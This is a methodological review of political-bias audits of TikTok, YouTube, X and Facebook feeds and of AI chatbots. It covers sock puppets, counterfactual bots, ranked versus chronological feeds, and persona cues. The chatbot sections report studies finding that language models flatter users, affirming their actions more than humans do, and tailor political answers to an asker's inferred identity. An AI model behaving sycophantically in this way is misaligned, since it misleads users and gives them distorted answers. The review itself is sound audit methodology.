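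The same model can estimate how lopsided TikTok's stock of videos would have to be. Let s be the ratio of Republican-side to Democratic-side videos in the stock, and w the extra weight given to a user's own side. Republican accounts see the videos in the ratio ws, and Democratic accounts see them in the ratio s/w, so the product of the two ratios is s². In Georgia, Republican accounts saw 58.7% Republican-side and 7.7% Democratic-side videos, a ratio of 7.6. Democratic accounts saw 17.3% and 39.7%, a ratio of 0.44. The product is about 3.3, so s is about 1.8, which means a stock that is 65% Republican-side. The figures for New York and Texas imply 61% and 67%. These estimates are rough because they assume a single stock and the same weight for every account.

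Whether the real stock was that lopsided depends on the measure. Ibrahim and colleagues classified a channel as partisan if at least 75% of its labelled videos favoured one party, and found 56 Democratic-aligned and 75 Republican-aligned channels. They also totalled the followers, videos and likes of the 50 largest channels on each side.

| Measure | Democratic-aligned | Republican-aligned | Republican share |
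|---|---|---|---|
| Channels found | 56 | 75 | 57% |
| Followers, 50 largest | 66.8 million | 87.3 million | 57% |
| Likes, 50 largest | 2.6 billion | 1.78 billion | 41% |
| Videos, 50 largest | 83,703 | 48,642 | 37% |

Republicans had more channels and followers, but not quite enough to explain the observed gap under a neutral rule. Democrats had published far more videos. If the number of videos is the right measure of supply, supply should have pushed the feed to the left, which makes the Republican skew harder to explain.

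The count of channels is also partly circular, because the team found the channels through videos that TikTok had shown to the team's accounts. If TikTok favoured Republican channels, they would have looked more numerous than they were. Outsiders have no reliable way to make an independent count. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded over 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to two sock puppets during the 2024 American and 2025 German election campaigns. When they searched for those posts through the platforms' official research tools, up to about half were missing. The losses were systematic rather than random, so the remaining posts are not a reliable basis for estimating each party's share.

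Another solution is to give every account the same content. Yan and Wu did this in their comment audit by choosing videos where at least a quarter of the sampled comments leaned each way. But TikTok reordered comments most strongly under videos with one-sided discussions, so when they looked for strong reordering in balanced discussions, only five videos remained, all from the public affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. An audit with fixed content also cannot reveal which videos a platform would have chosen to show each account.

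### Engagement as a cause and a result

Feeds rank posts partly by engagement, so if one side's posts attract more of it, a ranker with no political rule will favour that side. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, examined 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones attracted more engagement. This could give Republicans an advantage, because attacks made up 77% of the Republican-side videos that Ibrahim and colleagues collected and 64% of the Democratic-side ones. Attack videos in Ibrahim and colleagues' data got more views and likes than supportive ones, but about the same engagement per view.

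To test the explanation, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated a feed driven only by public engagement. For each week, they took all the videos their accounts had been shown so far and drew a random sample the size of one account's feed, with each video's chance of selection proportional to its likes. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the slant scores. They did the same with comments, views, shares, followers and other figures, separately and combined, sometimes giving newer videos more weight. (The article gives the number of versions as 48 in one place and 39 in another.) The real recommendations had a slant score of about +0.2. Every simulated feed scored well below that, and many leaned left.

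The team also used regression to estimate how likely a recommended video was to come from the opposing side, controlling for engagement. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report that Democratic accounts were still 2.8 times as likely as Republican ones to receive such a video. The equation in the *Nature* article, at least as printed, is flawed because it includes a separate constant for every account. No account changes party, so those constants would absorb the party difference that the equation is supposed to estimate. The preprint instead describes controls for state and week, which would not cause this problem.

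Adjusting for engagement is difficult because recommendations produce engagement. Suppose 5% of viewers like a Republican video and 5% like a Democratic one, but TikTok shows the first to 20,000 people and the second to 10,000, so they receive 1,000 and 500 likes. A simulation weighted by likes will pick the Republican video twice as often and appear to explain the whole skew, although viewers liked the two videos at the same rate. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to correct for this by also using likes and comments per recommendation, estimating recommendations as views minus shares. This estimate is crude because people also find videos through search and profile pages.

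This circularity tends to make engagement look like a better explanation than it is, so it does little to weaken the finding that public engagement explains only a small part of the skew. A more serious limit is that the simulated feeds contain only videos that TikTok had already shown to the team's accounts. If TikTok had held back popular Democratic videos from all the accounts, the simulation could not include them.

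Outsiders also cannot see watch time, which may matter more than likes. A young Democrat might watch an attack on Kamala Harris to the end out of irritation and never like it or comment. If many did, TikTok could end up showing Democrats more of these videos. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for signs of this in the comments. Republican-side comments made up 12.9% of those under Democratic-side videos, and Democratic-side comments made up 8.5% of those under Republican-side videos. The difference was not statistically significant, and the Democratic-side share would have to be the larger one to explain the skew. But most viewers never comment, so this is weak evidence about what they watch.

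The researchers therefore calculated how strongly a hidden signal, such as watch time, would have to favour Republican videos to account for the whole skew. It would have to do so 9.4 times as strongly as a combined score for comments, likes, views and shares does, or 98 times as strongly as likes alone. These multiples are large mainly because the measured gaps are tiny. The team rescaled each measure so that the lowest video scored 0 and the highest 1, which puts most videos close to 0 if a few go viral. On that scale, the gap in the combined score was 0.021, so the hidden signal would need a gap of about 0.2. Only TikTok has the data to check whether watch time differs by that much.

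### Identical twins, locations and test groups

Two accounts with the same history can still see different posts, because feeds change from minute to minute and platforms include some content at random. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak and colleagues dealt with this problem on Google by sending the same query at the same moment from pairs of identical accounts. They counted a difference between unlike accounts as personalisation only if it exceeded the difference between identical ones. If left and right accounts differ in eight of 50 posts on average, and identical accounts differ in six, politics explains only about two of the eight.

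Yan and Wu extended this idea to whole groups. Their nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts form 136 pairs, of which 72 cross party lines. For each video, they ranked the pairs from most similar to most different in comment order and calculated

R = (r_B - r_W) / (N(N - 1)/4)

where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different sides, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same side, and N is the number of accounts. R is about 0 if opposing accounts differ no more than similar ones. It reaches 1 if every opposing pair differs more than every similar pair. To see what chance alone could produce, the researchers shuffled the comment lists among the accounts 1,000 times. At least 14 of the 65 videos passed a test that chance would pass less than 1% of the time. Chance would give fewer than one such video in 65, so the reordering is real for some videos.

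Twin accounts show how large the noise is but do not remove its causes. One cause, location, is fairly easy to control for. A phone in Manhattan and one in suburban Texas may receive different local news, so Ibrahim and colleagues compared Democratic and Republican accounts only within the same state and week.

Test groups are harder to deal with. Platforms often try out a new version of their software on a random subset of users, and an account may stay in the same group for weeks. If half of all users are in such a test and an auditor runs three accounts on each side, there is a 69% chance that the two sides will have unequal numbers of accounts in the test. Adding new accounts helps with this, but watching the same six for longer does not. The TikTok team started 21 new accounts every week, which protects against this problem as well as against leftover history.

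### Lost accounts and videos without labels

Audits lose accounts when platforms suspend those that look automated or when phones fail. These losses can bias a comparison if they affect one side more, or if the surviving accounts differ from the lost ones. Ibrahim and colleagues kept 108 of 162 planned runs in New York, 84 of 162 in Texas and 131 of 243 in Georgia. They analysed opposing accounts in pairs, so neither party dominates the results for any week. Pairing would not remove the bias if TikTok was more likely to suspend, for example, Republican accounts with unusually political feeds, because the remaining Republican feeds would then be less political than average.

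The missing weeks also make the states hard to compare. Texas has data for only 18 of the 27 weeks, so its average covers a different mix of early and late weeks from Georgia's. That mix affects the averages because the feeds became more partisan as the election approached.

Auditors sometimes remove accounts on purpose. Yan and Wu dropped the three seeded accounts that failed their check of the For You feed, and gave four others extra training before accepting them. This suits their question of whether TikTok orders comments differently once it has detected a user's politics. But the remaining 17 accounts can't be used to estimate how readily TikTok detects users' politics, because the accounts whose politics it failed to detect were removed.

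Missing transcripts can also create a skew. Ibrahim and colleagues had transcripts for only 22.8% of the unique videos, which accounted for 26.2% of all recommendations. If Republican creators talk to the camera and Democratic ones put text over music, transcripts will capture more of the Republican videos. The team checked 4,000 videos without transcripts and found no significant sign of this, but few of them were political, so the check could have missed a moderate difference. The analysis also excluded 10.6% of the political videos because the language models' labels conflicted.

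### Counting accounts instead of videos

A large number of videos can make an audit look more precise than it is. Videos that the same account sees are not independent, because one early recommendation can influence hundreds of later ones. An auditor who treats each video as a separate observation will underestimate the noise. If an account sees m political videos, and the correlation between videos within an account is ρ, the variance of the group average is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of

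1 + (m - 1)ρ

A typical seeded account in the TikTok study saw about 70 political videos with transcripts. Even a correlation of 0.05 between videos shown to the same account would multiply the variance of that account's average by about 4.5. The margin of error would then be roughly twice as wide as one that treats the videos as independent, and the 70 videos would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

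Ibrahim and colleagues allowed for correlation within accounts and weeks in their regressions, but not in some simpler tests that compare raw shares of videos. One of these tests found that Democratic accounts saw far more attacks on their own party than Republican accounts did, with a chi-squared statistic of 234. The usual threshold for significance is 3.84, so the statistic would have to be divided by more than 61 to lose significance, which would require a correlation within accounts of almost 0.9. Another test found that Democratic accounts saw slightly more praise of the opposing party, with a statistic of 4.94. A correlation within accounts of just 0.005 would make that difference insignificant.

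## Real users and platform experiments as a check on scripted accounts

Sock puppets follow a script, so adding more of them makes an audit more precise but not more realistic. People skip videos, search for others and click on links that friends send them. Some researchers have therefore replayed real people's viewing histories on YouTube, and others have compared ranked with unranked feeds for real users of Twitter, Facebook and Instagram.

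### How much depends on the script

Some audits of YouTube have found that it favours popular videos, and others that it steers viewers towards niche and extreme ones. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, tested whether differences in audit methods could explain the disagreement. They trained each sock puppet on 32 videos. One set came from fringe forums on subjects such as the flat earth and averaged 25,000 views, while the other covered the same subjects but averaged 5.9 million. Each sock puppet then opened an obscure or popular video on an unrelated subject and followed recommendations for ten steps.

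The starting video influenced the recommendations considerably more than the 32 training videos did. Two political accounts with matched histories could therefore get different recommendations because of the last video each one opened. If an auditor starts every account from the same neutral video, that video may hide much of the effect of the accounts' histories.

Chandio and colleagues also concluded that auditors can save money by using browser cookies instead of logged-in accounts, and by watching only part of each training video. Cookies may be a riskier shortcut for a political audit. Chandio's team measured the popularity, topics and variety of the recommended videos, but not their slant. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) found in tests that recommendations matched the watch history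 differently for logged-in and logged-out accounts, and used only logged-in ones.

### Replaying a real person's history

If a sock puppet follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up with partisan videos, the recommendations are not necessarily to blame. A person with the same history might have picked equally partisan videos without them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed counterfactual bots to make that comparison:

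1. The researchers take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched, from a Nielsen panel that records Americans' desktop browsing.
2. Four bots watch the first 60 videos in order, which gives YouTube the same history for all four.
3. One bot, the control, watches the other 60 videos that the person went on to watch.
4. The remaining bots follow recommendations blindly. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
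5. The researchers compare the partisan scores of the videos that the control and the other bots watched in the second half.

For each blind bot, they calculate

preference = y_user - y_rule

where y_user is the partisan score of the control's videos and y_rule is the score of the blind bot's videos. For a right-wing user, a positive number means that the person watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

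The team used 125 histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. The far-right group made up only about 1% of the full pool of histories, so a random sample would have included almost none. The researchers ran most histories more than once to average out random differences between identical bots. They labelled a channel "far right" if its score was more than two standard deviations to the right of the average, so the label is statistical and doesn't judge each video.

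For centrist users, the blind bots and the control watched similar videos. For far-right users, the blind bots watched videos that were less partisan than the control's. This gap widened by 0.002 to 0.003 with each additional far-right video in the first half, so twenty more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three quarters of a standard deviation. The pattern was similar for far-left users.

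This is compatible with the sock puppet audit by Haroon and colleagues, in which YouTube recommended videos that matched an account's politics, because the two studies compare the recommendations with different things. Suppose an account with no history gets recommendations with an average score of 0, an account with a far-right history gets +0.1, and the person behind that history chooses videos averaging +0.2. An ordinary audit compares the first two numbers and finds accommodation of 0.1. A study with counterfactual bots compares the last two and finds that the recommendations are 0.1 more moderate than the person's choices. Neither comparison shows whether YouTube treats the left and right alike.

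Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap a measure of the user's preference, which goes a little too far. The real user also saw recommendations while building the recorded history. If those recommendations had given the user a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the user's own.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing changes. Bots replayed 30 or 120 videos from the history of a far-right user and then switched to the history of a centrist one. Far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar about 30 videos after the switch, regardless of how long the earlier history was. A few stayed on the homepage for at least 90 videos, and the homepage changed more slowly after the longer history. An auditor who seeds an account and then lets it browse neutrally may therefore find strong accommodation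 on the homepage and very little in the sidebar.

The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and imitated only desktop users. Both shortcuts could affect the results. For example, YouTube may treat a video watched months ago differently from one watched yesterday.

### Why blind clicking finds videos that people avoid

Sock puppets that click on everything have often ended up with extreme videos, but records of real browsing suggest that people reach such videos mostly through subscriptions and outside links. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show how both findings can be true.

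Their simulated platform has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. A video's utility is the value a given user gets from it. Far-right videos have high utility for a few users and almost none for the rest. The platform has no access to these utilities. It finds the ten users whose viewing histories are most similar to a given user's and recommends what they watched, a method called collaborative filtering.

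In the first simulation, new users click at random on one of 20 recommended videos, as a simple sock puppet does. Wherever they start, they see more and more of both extremes. For those who start with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% after 20 clicks, compared with 12.5% of the catalogue. One click on a niche video makes a user look similar to the small group who watch many such videos, so the platform recommends more of them.

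In the second simulation, users choose videos in proportion to their utility. Suppose three of the 20 recommendations are far-right videos, and a centrist values each of them a tenth as much as each of the others. A user who clicks at random picks a far-right video 15% of the time (3/20), while the centrist picks one 1.7% of the time (0.3/17.3). The platform then has little basis for matching the centrist with far-right viewers.

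To decide whether the platform amplifies a topic, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare what users watch with what they would choose from the whole catalogue:

relative utility of a topic = total utility of its videos / total utility of all videos

The platform amplifies the topic for a user if the topic's share of what the user watches is above this threshold. Once users chose by utility, the extreme topics never exceeded the threshold on average. The platform slightly reduced their share, even for users who liked them.

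The researchers present this as a possible explanation, not a realistic model of YouTube. They tried only one set of parameters, and they assumed that the tastes of the users in their model never change, which rules out radicalisation. The result also applies to niche content in general, and they point out that videos on Japanese carpentry could follow the same pattern.

The paradox is therefore a serious problem for a claim that YouTube leads ordinary people to extremes, but less of one for the finding that Republican accounts on TikTok got more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Both groups of accounts followed the same script, and the simulation is symmetric between left and right. The size of the gap is less certain, because the TikTok accounts watched each video for up to ten seconds, while a real Democrat could swipe past every attack on Democrats and might soon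 see fewer.

### Comparing ranked and chronological feeds

Researchers can also run Duskin and colleagues' comparison of ranked and chronological feeds with real users, without inventing any behaviour. The chronological feed is a natural comparison because the user, the moment and the follow list stay the same. But a ranked feed may also contain older posts and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of choosing accounts with the effect of ordering their posts. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people write posts to do well in ranked feeds and follow accounts that a ranked feed once showed them.

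Twitter ran a very large test of this kind on itself. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, some of whom worked for the company, compared this group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They studied tweets by national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020, and calculated

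amplification = (share of ranked users reached / share of chronological users reached) - 1

In six of the seven countries, all but Germany, ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, with 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, followed by Britain, with 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

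When Huszár and colleagues examined politicians individually, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. The results can differ because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians each reach 10 people in chronological feeds, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each audience to 20. If both politicians now reach the same 20 people, the party still reaches 20 and its amplification is zero. If their audiences still don't overlap, the party reaches 40 and its amplification is 100%. Each politician's own amplification is 100% in both cases. An auditor who counts posts from each author could therefore miss a party advantage that Twitter's measure detects, or find one that it misses.

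The two groups of users also influenced each other, because a tweet that did well in ranked feeds could reach a chronological user through a retweet. This made the groups more alike, so the true effects were probably larger than the measured ones. The effects were in the same direction as the small shift to the right that Duskin and colleagues found with sock puppets on Twitter in 2022. Duskin's team collected its feeds in the month after Elon Musk bought the company that October.

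### What readers thought of the ranked tweets

Unlike sock puppets, real users can report whether they wanted to see a post. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users this question for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the team also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

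Tweets from the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and expressed more anger, by 0.47. Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (-0.18). When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what people said they wanted, the new feed had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The ranked feed had evidently included some of these tweets that readers didn't want, which lends some support to the idea that irritated Democrats contributed to the TikTok skew by watching attacks on their party to the end.

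In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to examine which accounts gained visibility from the ranking. Participants in the original study were mostly left-leaning, so the team matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one.

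The team then controlled for how often an account posted agitating tweets, whether Musk had recently replied to or retweeted it, whether it was verified, and several other traits. With these controls, right-leaning accounts gained no more than neutral ones. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that the right-leaning accounts probably benefited from their behaviour and Musk's attention rather than from their politics as such.

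The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after all the controls, so some of the gap between left and right remained. Musk had also interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected if politics made no difference, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half the expected 55. If the ranking boosted accounts close to a partisan owner, controlling for that closeness would remove part of the political skew that an auditor wants to measure.

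### The disputed Facebook baseline

The best-known platform experiments are the studies Meta worked on with academics during the 2020 American election. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023) reports that four of them followed tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users and found no significant effect of altered feeds on political attitudes. One of the four, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved randomly chosen volunteers to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December.

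These volunteers spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Facebook's ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than its chronological feed, which seemed to show that ranking protects users from misinformation.

But Facebook's ranking was not in its normal state, because Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election, many of them meant to make unreliable news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this altered the comparison group during the experiment, and that the published article had not mentioned it. In separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November. According to Courthouse News,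 the experiment's independent observer told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and had applied throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (1 - 0.591/0.76 = 0.22). Because the drop covered only the last 51 of the 91 days, the figure would be closer to 32%. The emergency changes therefore probably explain some of ranking's apparent benefit, but not all of it. This rough calculation combines two definitions of "untrustworthy", however, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

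Platforms can also change without notice during a scripted audit. Matched accounts are fairly well protected, because a change reaches both on the same day, but it may still affect one side more. The audit's results would then be accurate for that month but not typical of the platform.

A newer experiment from the Meta project had the same altered baseline, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. The experiment also measured how much 231 million Facebook accounts saw from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content. A sock puppet can show what a heavy consumer of these sources would see, but not how many such people there are.

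### Switching X's algorithm on

Most participants in the Facebook experiment had already used the ranked feed for years, so its effects on them might have persisted after they stopped using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X, where users can choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

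Among the people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties didn't change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on attitudes, as on Facebook, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

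Some participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. Among political posts, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. As with these real users, the ranked feed showed Morosini and colleagues' sock puppets more right-leaning content, whether their persona was on the left or the right.

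*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) appears to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that X boosted voices their partisan accounts would agree with. In late 2023, 243 X users spent one week with only the ranked feed and one with only the chronological feed. In the ranked week, the news sources they saw were less extreme and less in line with their own politics. But Wang, Huang and colleagues scored only tweets that linked to a news site, which made up 0.94% of tweets in the ranked week and 3.26% in the chronological week, whereas Ye and colleagues counted authors. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking made posts from news organisations 58% less common and posts from political activists 27% more common. The few remaining news links can become more moderate while the feed as a whole becomes more partisan.

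Wang and colleagues also recorded what people saw before the experiment changed anything. Two thirds of the tweets came from outside both feeds, such as from profile pages. An audit of the For You feed, with real or artificial users, leaves out all of these tweets.

The effect of switching the algorithm on may have lasted because it changed whom people followed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. If F0 is a person's follow list before using the ranked feed, F1 the list afterwards, and S the slant of what the person sees, the full effect of the algorithm on the feed is

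S(ranked, F1) - S(chronological, F0) = [S(ranked, F1) - S(chronological, F1)] + [S(chronological, F1) - S(chronological, F0)]

Comparing a person's two feeds at one moment measures only the first bracket. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the second by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had switched with those of people who had not. Posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in the feeds of those who had switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). That is about three times the 2.9-point difference between the two feeds, although the larger figure counts posts by conservative accounts and the smaller counts conservative posts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond to the algorithm differently from those who never left the default, in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

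Duskin and colleagues found that follow lists matter far more than ranking, but part of a follow list's influence may come from the algorithm's earlier effect on whom the user followed. Ye and colleagues kept their accounts' follow lists fixed, so they could measure the direct effect of ranking but not its effect through new follows. Measuring both requires sock puppets that follow people the feed shows them, as Morosini and colleagues' accounts did, and the result then depends on whether they choose whom to follow as a real person would.

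## What changes when the answer is written rather than ranked

A chatbot can answer a political question without a follow list or viewing history, so several problems with feed audits disappear. Others get worse because the chatbot receives the user's politics and question in the same text.

### Asking the same question again

A stateless query leaves the model unchanged, so a researcher can repeat the question with a different persona cue and the model starts from the same point. The TikTok team had to wipe 21 phones every week for a fresh start. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models by repeating survey questions and changing only who was asking. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another presented the asker as a progressive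 Democrat. These personas have no follow lists to match, and one persona's questions can't affect the answers another gets.

Repeated answers to the same question are also independent of each other, unlike the videos in one TikTok account's feed, so an auditor who asks a question 1,000 times gets 1,000 independent observations. But a precise result on gun control doesn't show how the chatbot answers questions about immigration, so the number of questions limits a chatbot audit as the number of accounts limited feed studies.

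Researchers in such an audit lose some answers rather than accounts. In a follow-up test, Törnberg and Schimmel could not use 122 of 2,160 replies. Such losses could bias the result if a chatbot refuses one persona more often than the other.

A company may also update its model during a study. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on psychological research with language models, warns that researchers may then compare two versions without knowing it. An API often lets them request a dated version that stays the same, but consumer apps seldom do. States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of chatbots on American voters' questions, describes a change in Google's AI answers that appeared larger for election queries than for others.

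### Supply, ranking and engagement

A chatbot writes each answer rather than choosing from a stock of finished ones, so an auditor cannot count how many were available on each side. The closest equivalent to that stock is the training text, which companies rarely publish.

Chatbots also have no chronological feed to use as a baseline. Auditors usually substitute a question with no persona cue, but this does not remove the user the way a chronological feed removes the ranking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely sender of an unmarked survey question, 94% of 353 replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. The baseline lean in such an audit may therefore be the slant of answers meant for academics. Auditors of X similarly struggled to choose a baseline user.

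Engagement affects chatbots mainly through training. Companies collect people's judgments of which answers are better and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If people prefer answers that agree with or flatter them, the model will learn to be sycophantic. Cheng and Jurafsky (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, although this alone doesn't show that preference training was the cause. A test persona can't start a feedback loop of clicks and recommendations with a chatbot, because the model doesn't change between queries. But outsiders can't adjust for raters' preferences as the TikTok team adjusted for likes, because companies keep most preference data private.

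When a chatbot searches the web, its answer again depends on which sources are available and how they are ranked. During the final week of Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers asked AI models which party various imaginary voters should support. They used 36,300 profiles that differed in gender, region and political views, according to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an account by one of the researchers. The voters' policy preferences influenced the advice most. But Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, reports that the models overwhelmingly directed left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to many news sites blocking AI companies' crawlers while party sites remain open.

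An auditor can look for such effects by asking each question with search on and with search off. This is the closest chatbot equivalent to comparing ranked and chronological feeds, though turning search off also removes the model's access to recent facts.

| Problem in feed audits | Counterpart in chatbot audits | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal follow lists | Wording of the persona cue | Disappears for stateless queries, but may return with memory |
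| Early clicks shape later recommendations | Early messages shape later answers | Disappears for single questions, but returns in conversations |
| Lopsided supply of posts | Training text, and web pages if search is on | Changes form and becomes harder to measure |
| Engagement | Human preferences in training | Changes form and becomes harder to observe |
| Differences between identical accounts | Random variation and sensitivity to wording | Persists, but costs less to measure |
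| Suspended accounts | Refusals and unusable answers | Changes form |
| Platform updates and test groups | Model updates and test groups | Largely disappears with a fixed API version, but persists in apps |
| Liberal and conservative accounts differ in more than politics | The cue suggests other traits, or a request | Gets worse |

### What a label suggests besides politics

The problem in the last row is older than the internet. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised paired tests of hiring because two testers with the same education and experience can still differ in ways that researchers did not match. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), sets out the argument formally. In its simplest version, the average difference in treatment between black and white testers is

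gap = γ + E(X_B) - E(X_W)

where γ is the effect of race itself, and E(X_B) and E(X_W) are the average unmatched qualities that employers see or assume in black and white applicants. The gap equals γ only if those two averages are the same. Careful matching on everything else can even increase the bias, because small remaining differences then carry more weight.

Landgrave and Weller's *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) examines whether names cause the same problem in a correspondence test. As Neumark explains, American law doesn't need to separate γ from the rest of the gap. It forbids employers to make assumptions based on race, so the whole gap counts as discrimination.

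Political scientists have a name for the condition that such tests need. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, consider surveys that give people one of two versions of a story. The versions are information equivalent if they leave each person's beliefs about everything else the same:

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0)

Here Z is the version, and B_i stands for person i's beliefs about the background of the story. Assigning versions at random doesn't guarantee that these beliefs are the same across versions, because the difference arises after people read the text.

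To test the condition, Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, describing it as either a democracy or not a democracy, and asked about ten other features. In the basic version, calling the country a democracy changed people's beliefs about all ten. For example, people thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, majority Christian and allied with the United States. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract didn't help. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences on those points, but not on religion or wealth.

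The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a president survived an assassination attempt and the country remained a democracy, or died and the army took over. An equivalent story is hard to write for a political persona. A user who says "I registered as a Republican by mistake" has a party by accident, but the statement no longer suggests Republican views.

Language models make similar inferences. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a shopper considering 40 products and varied only the current price. When that price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for the product in the past and for a competing product. Simulated demand rose and then fell as the price increased, while demand among about 1,000 real people fell throughout. The study simulated customers rather than users asking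 for advice, but a persona cue gives a chatbot the same opportunity to fill in missing details.

### One sentence with several readings

Suppose a parent asks whether school vouchers, which help families pay for private schools, are a good idea. A chatbot's answer scores -0.4 with no cue and +0.3 when the parent first says "I am a conservative Republican". The stated politics may explain the whole 0.7 shift, but the sentence can also affect the answer in other ways.

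A parent who identifies as conservative is more likely to be religious and want a church school, which is a practical reason to discuss vouchers favourably. The family is also more likely to live in a rural area, where there may be no private school nearby and a voucher may be of little use. The effects of religion and region could therefore partly cancel out. The chatbot may also treat the sentence stating the parent's politics as a request for an answer in a conservative voice. Törnberg and Schimmel's wording, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", could be read that way.

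To isolate religion, the auditor might try "I go to church every week" on its own. But churchgoing also suggests conservative politics, so this cue, too, carries more than one signal. If the score rises from -0.4 to -0.1, the auditor can't attribute 0.3 of the original 0.7 to religion alone.

The auditor could instead write "I am a conservative Republican, I'm not religious and I live in Boston". This specifies religion and region, but it describes an unusual conservative, perhaps a libertarian who likes vouchers because they create competition. Dafoe and colleagues point out that adding one detail can increase the differences in beliefs about another. Gui and Toubia found a related problem in their simulations, where details added as controls received more weight than real shoppers would give them.

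A simpler check is to ask the model, in a separate query with the same cue, where the user probably lives and whether the user is religious. If the guesses differ between the liberal and conservative personas, the cue conveys more than the user's politics. If they don't differ, the cue may still convey more, because a model's stated assumptions may not match what influences its answers.

Whether bundling is a flaw depends on what the auditor claims. An auditor who wants to know what answer people get after calling themselves conservative Republicans can leave the bundle intact, much as the law does with names, but one who claims that the chatbot responds to politics itself has to rule out the other readings.

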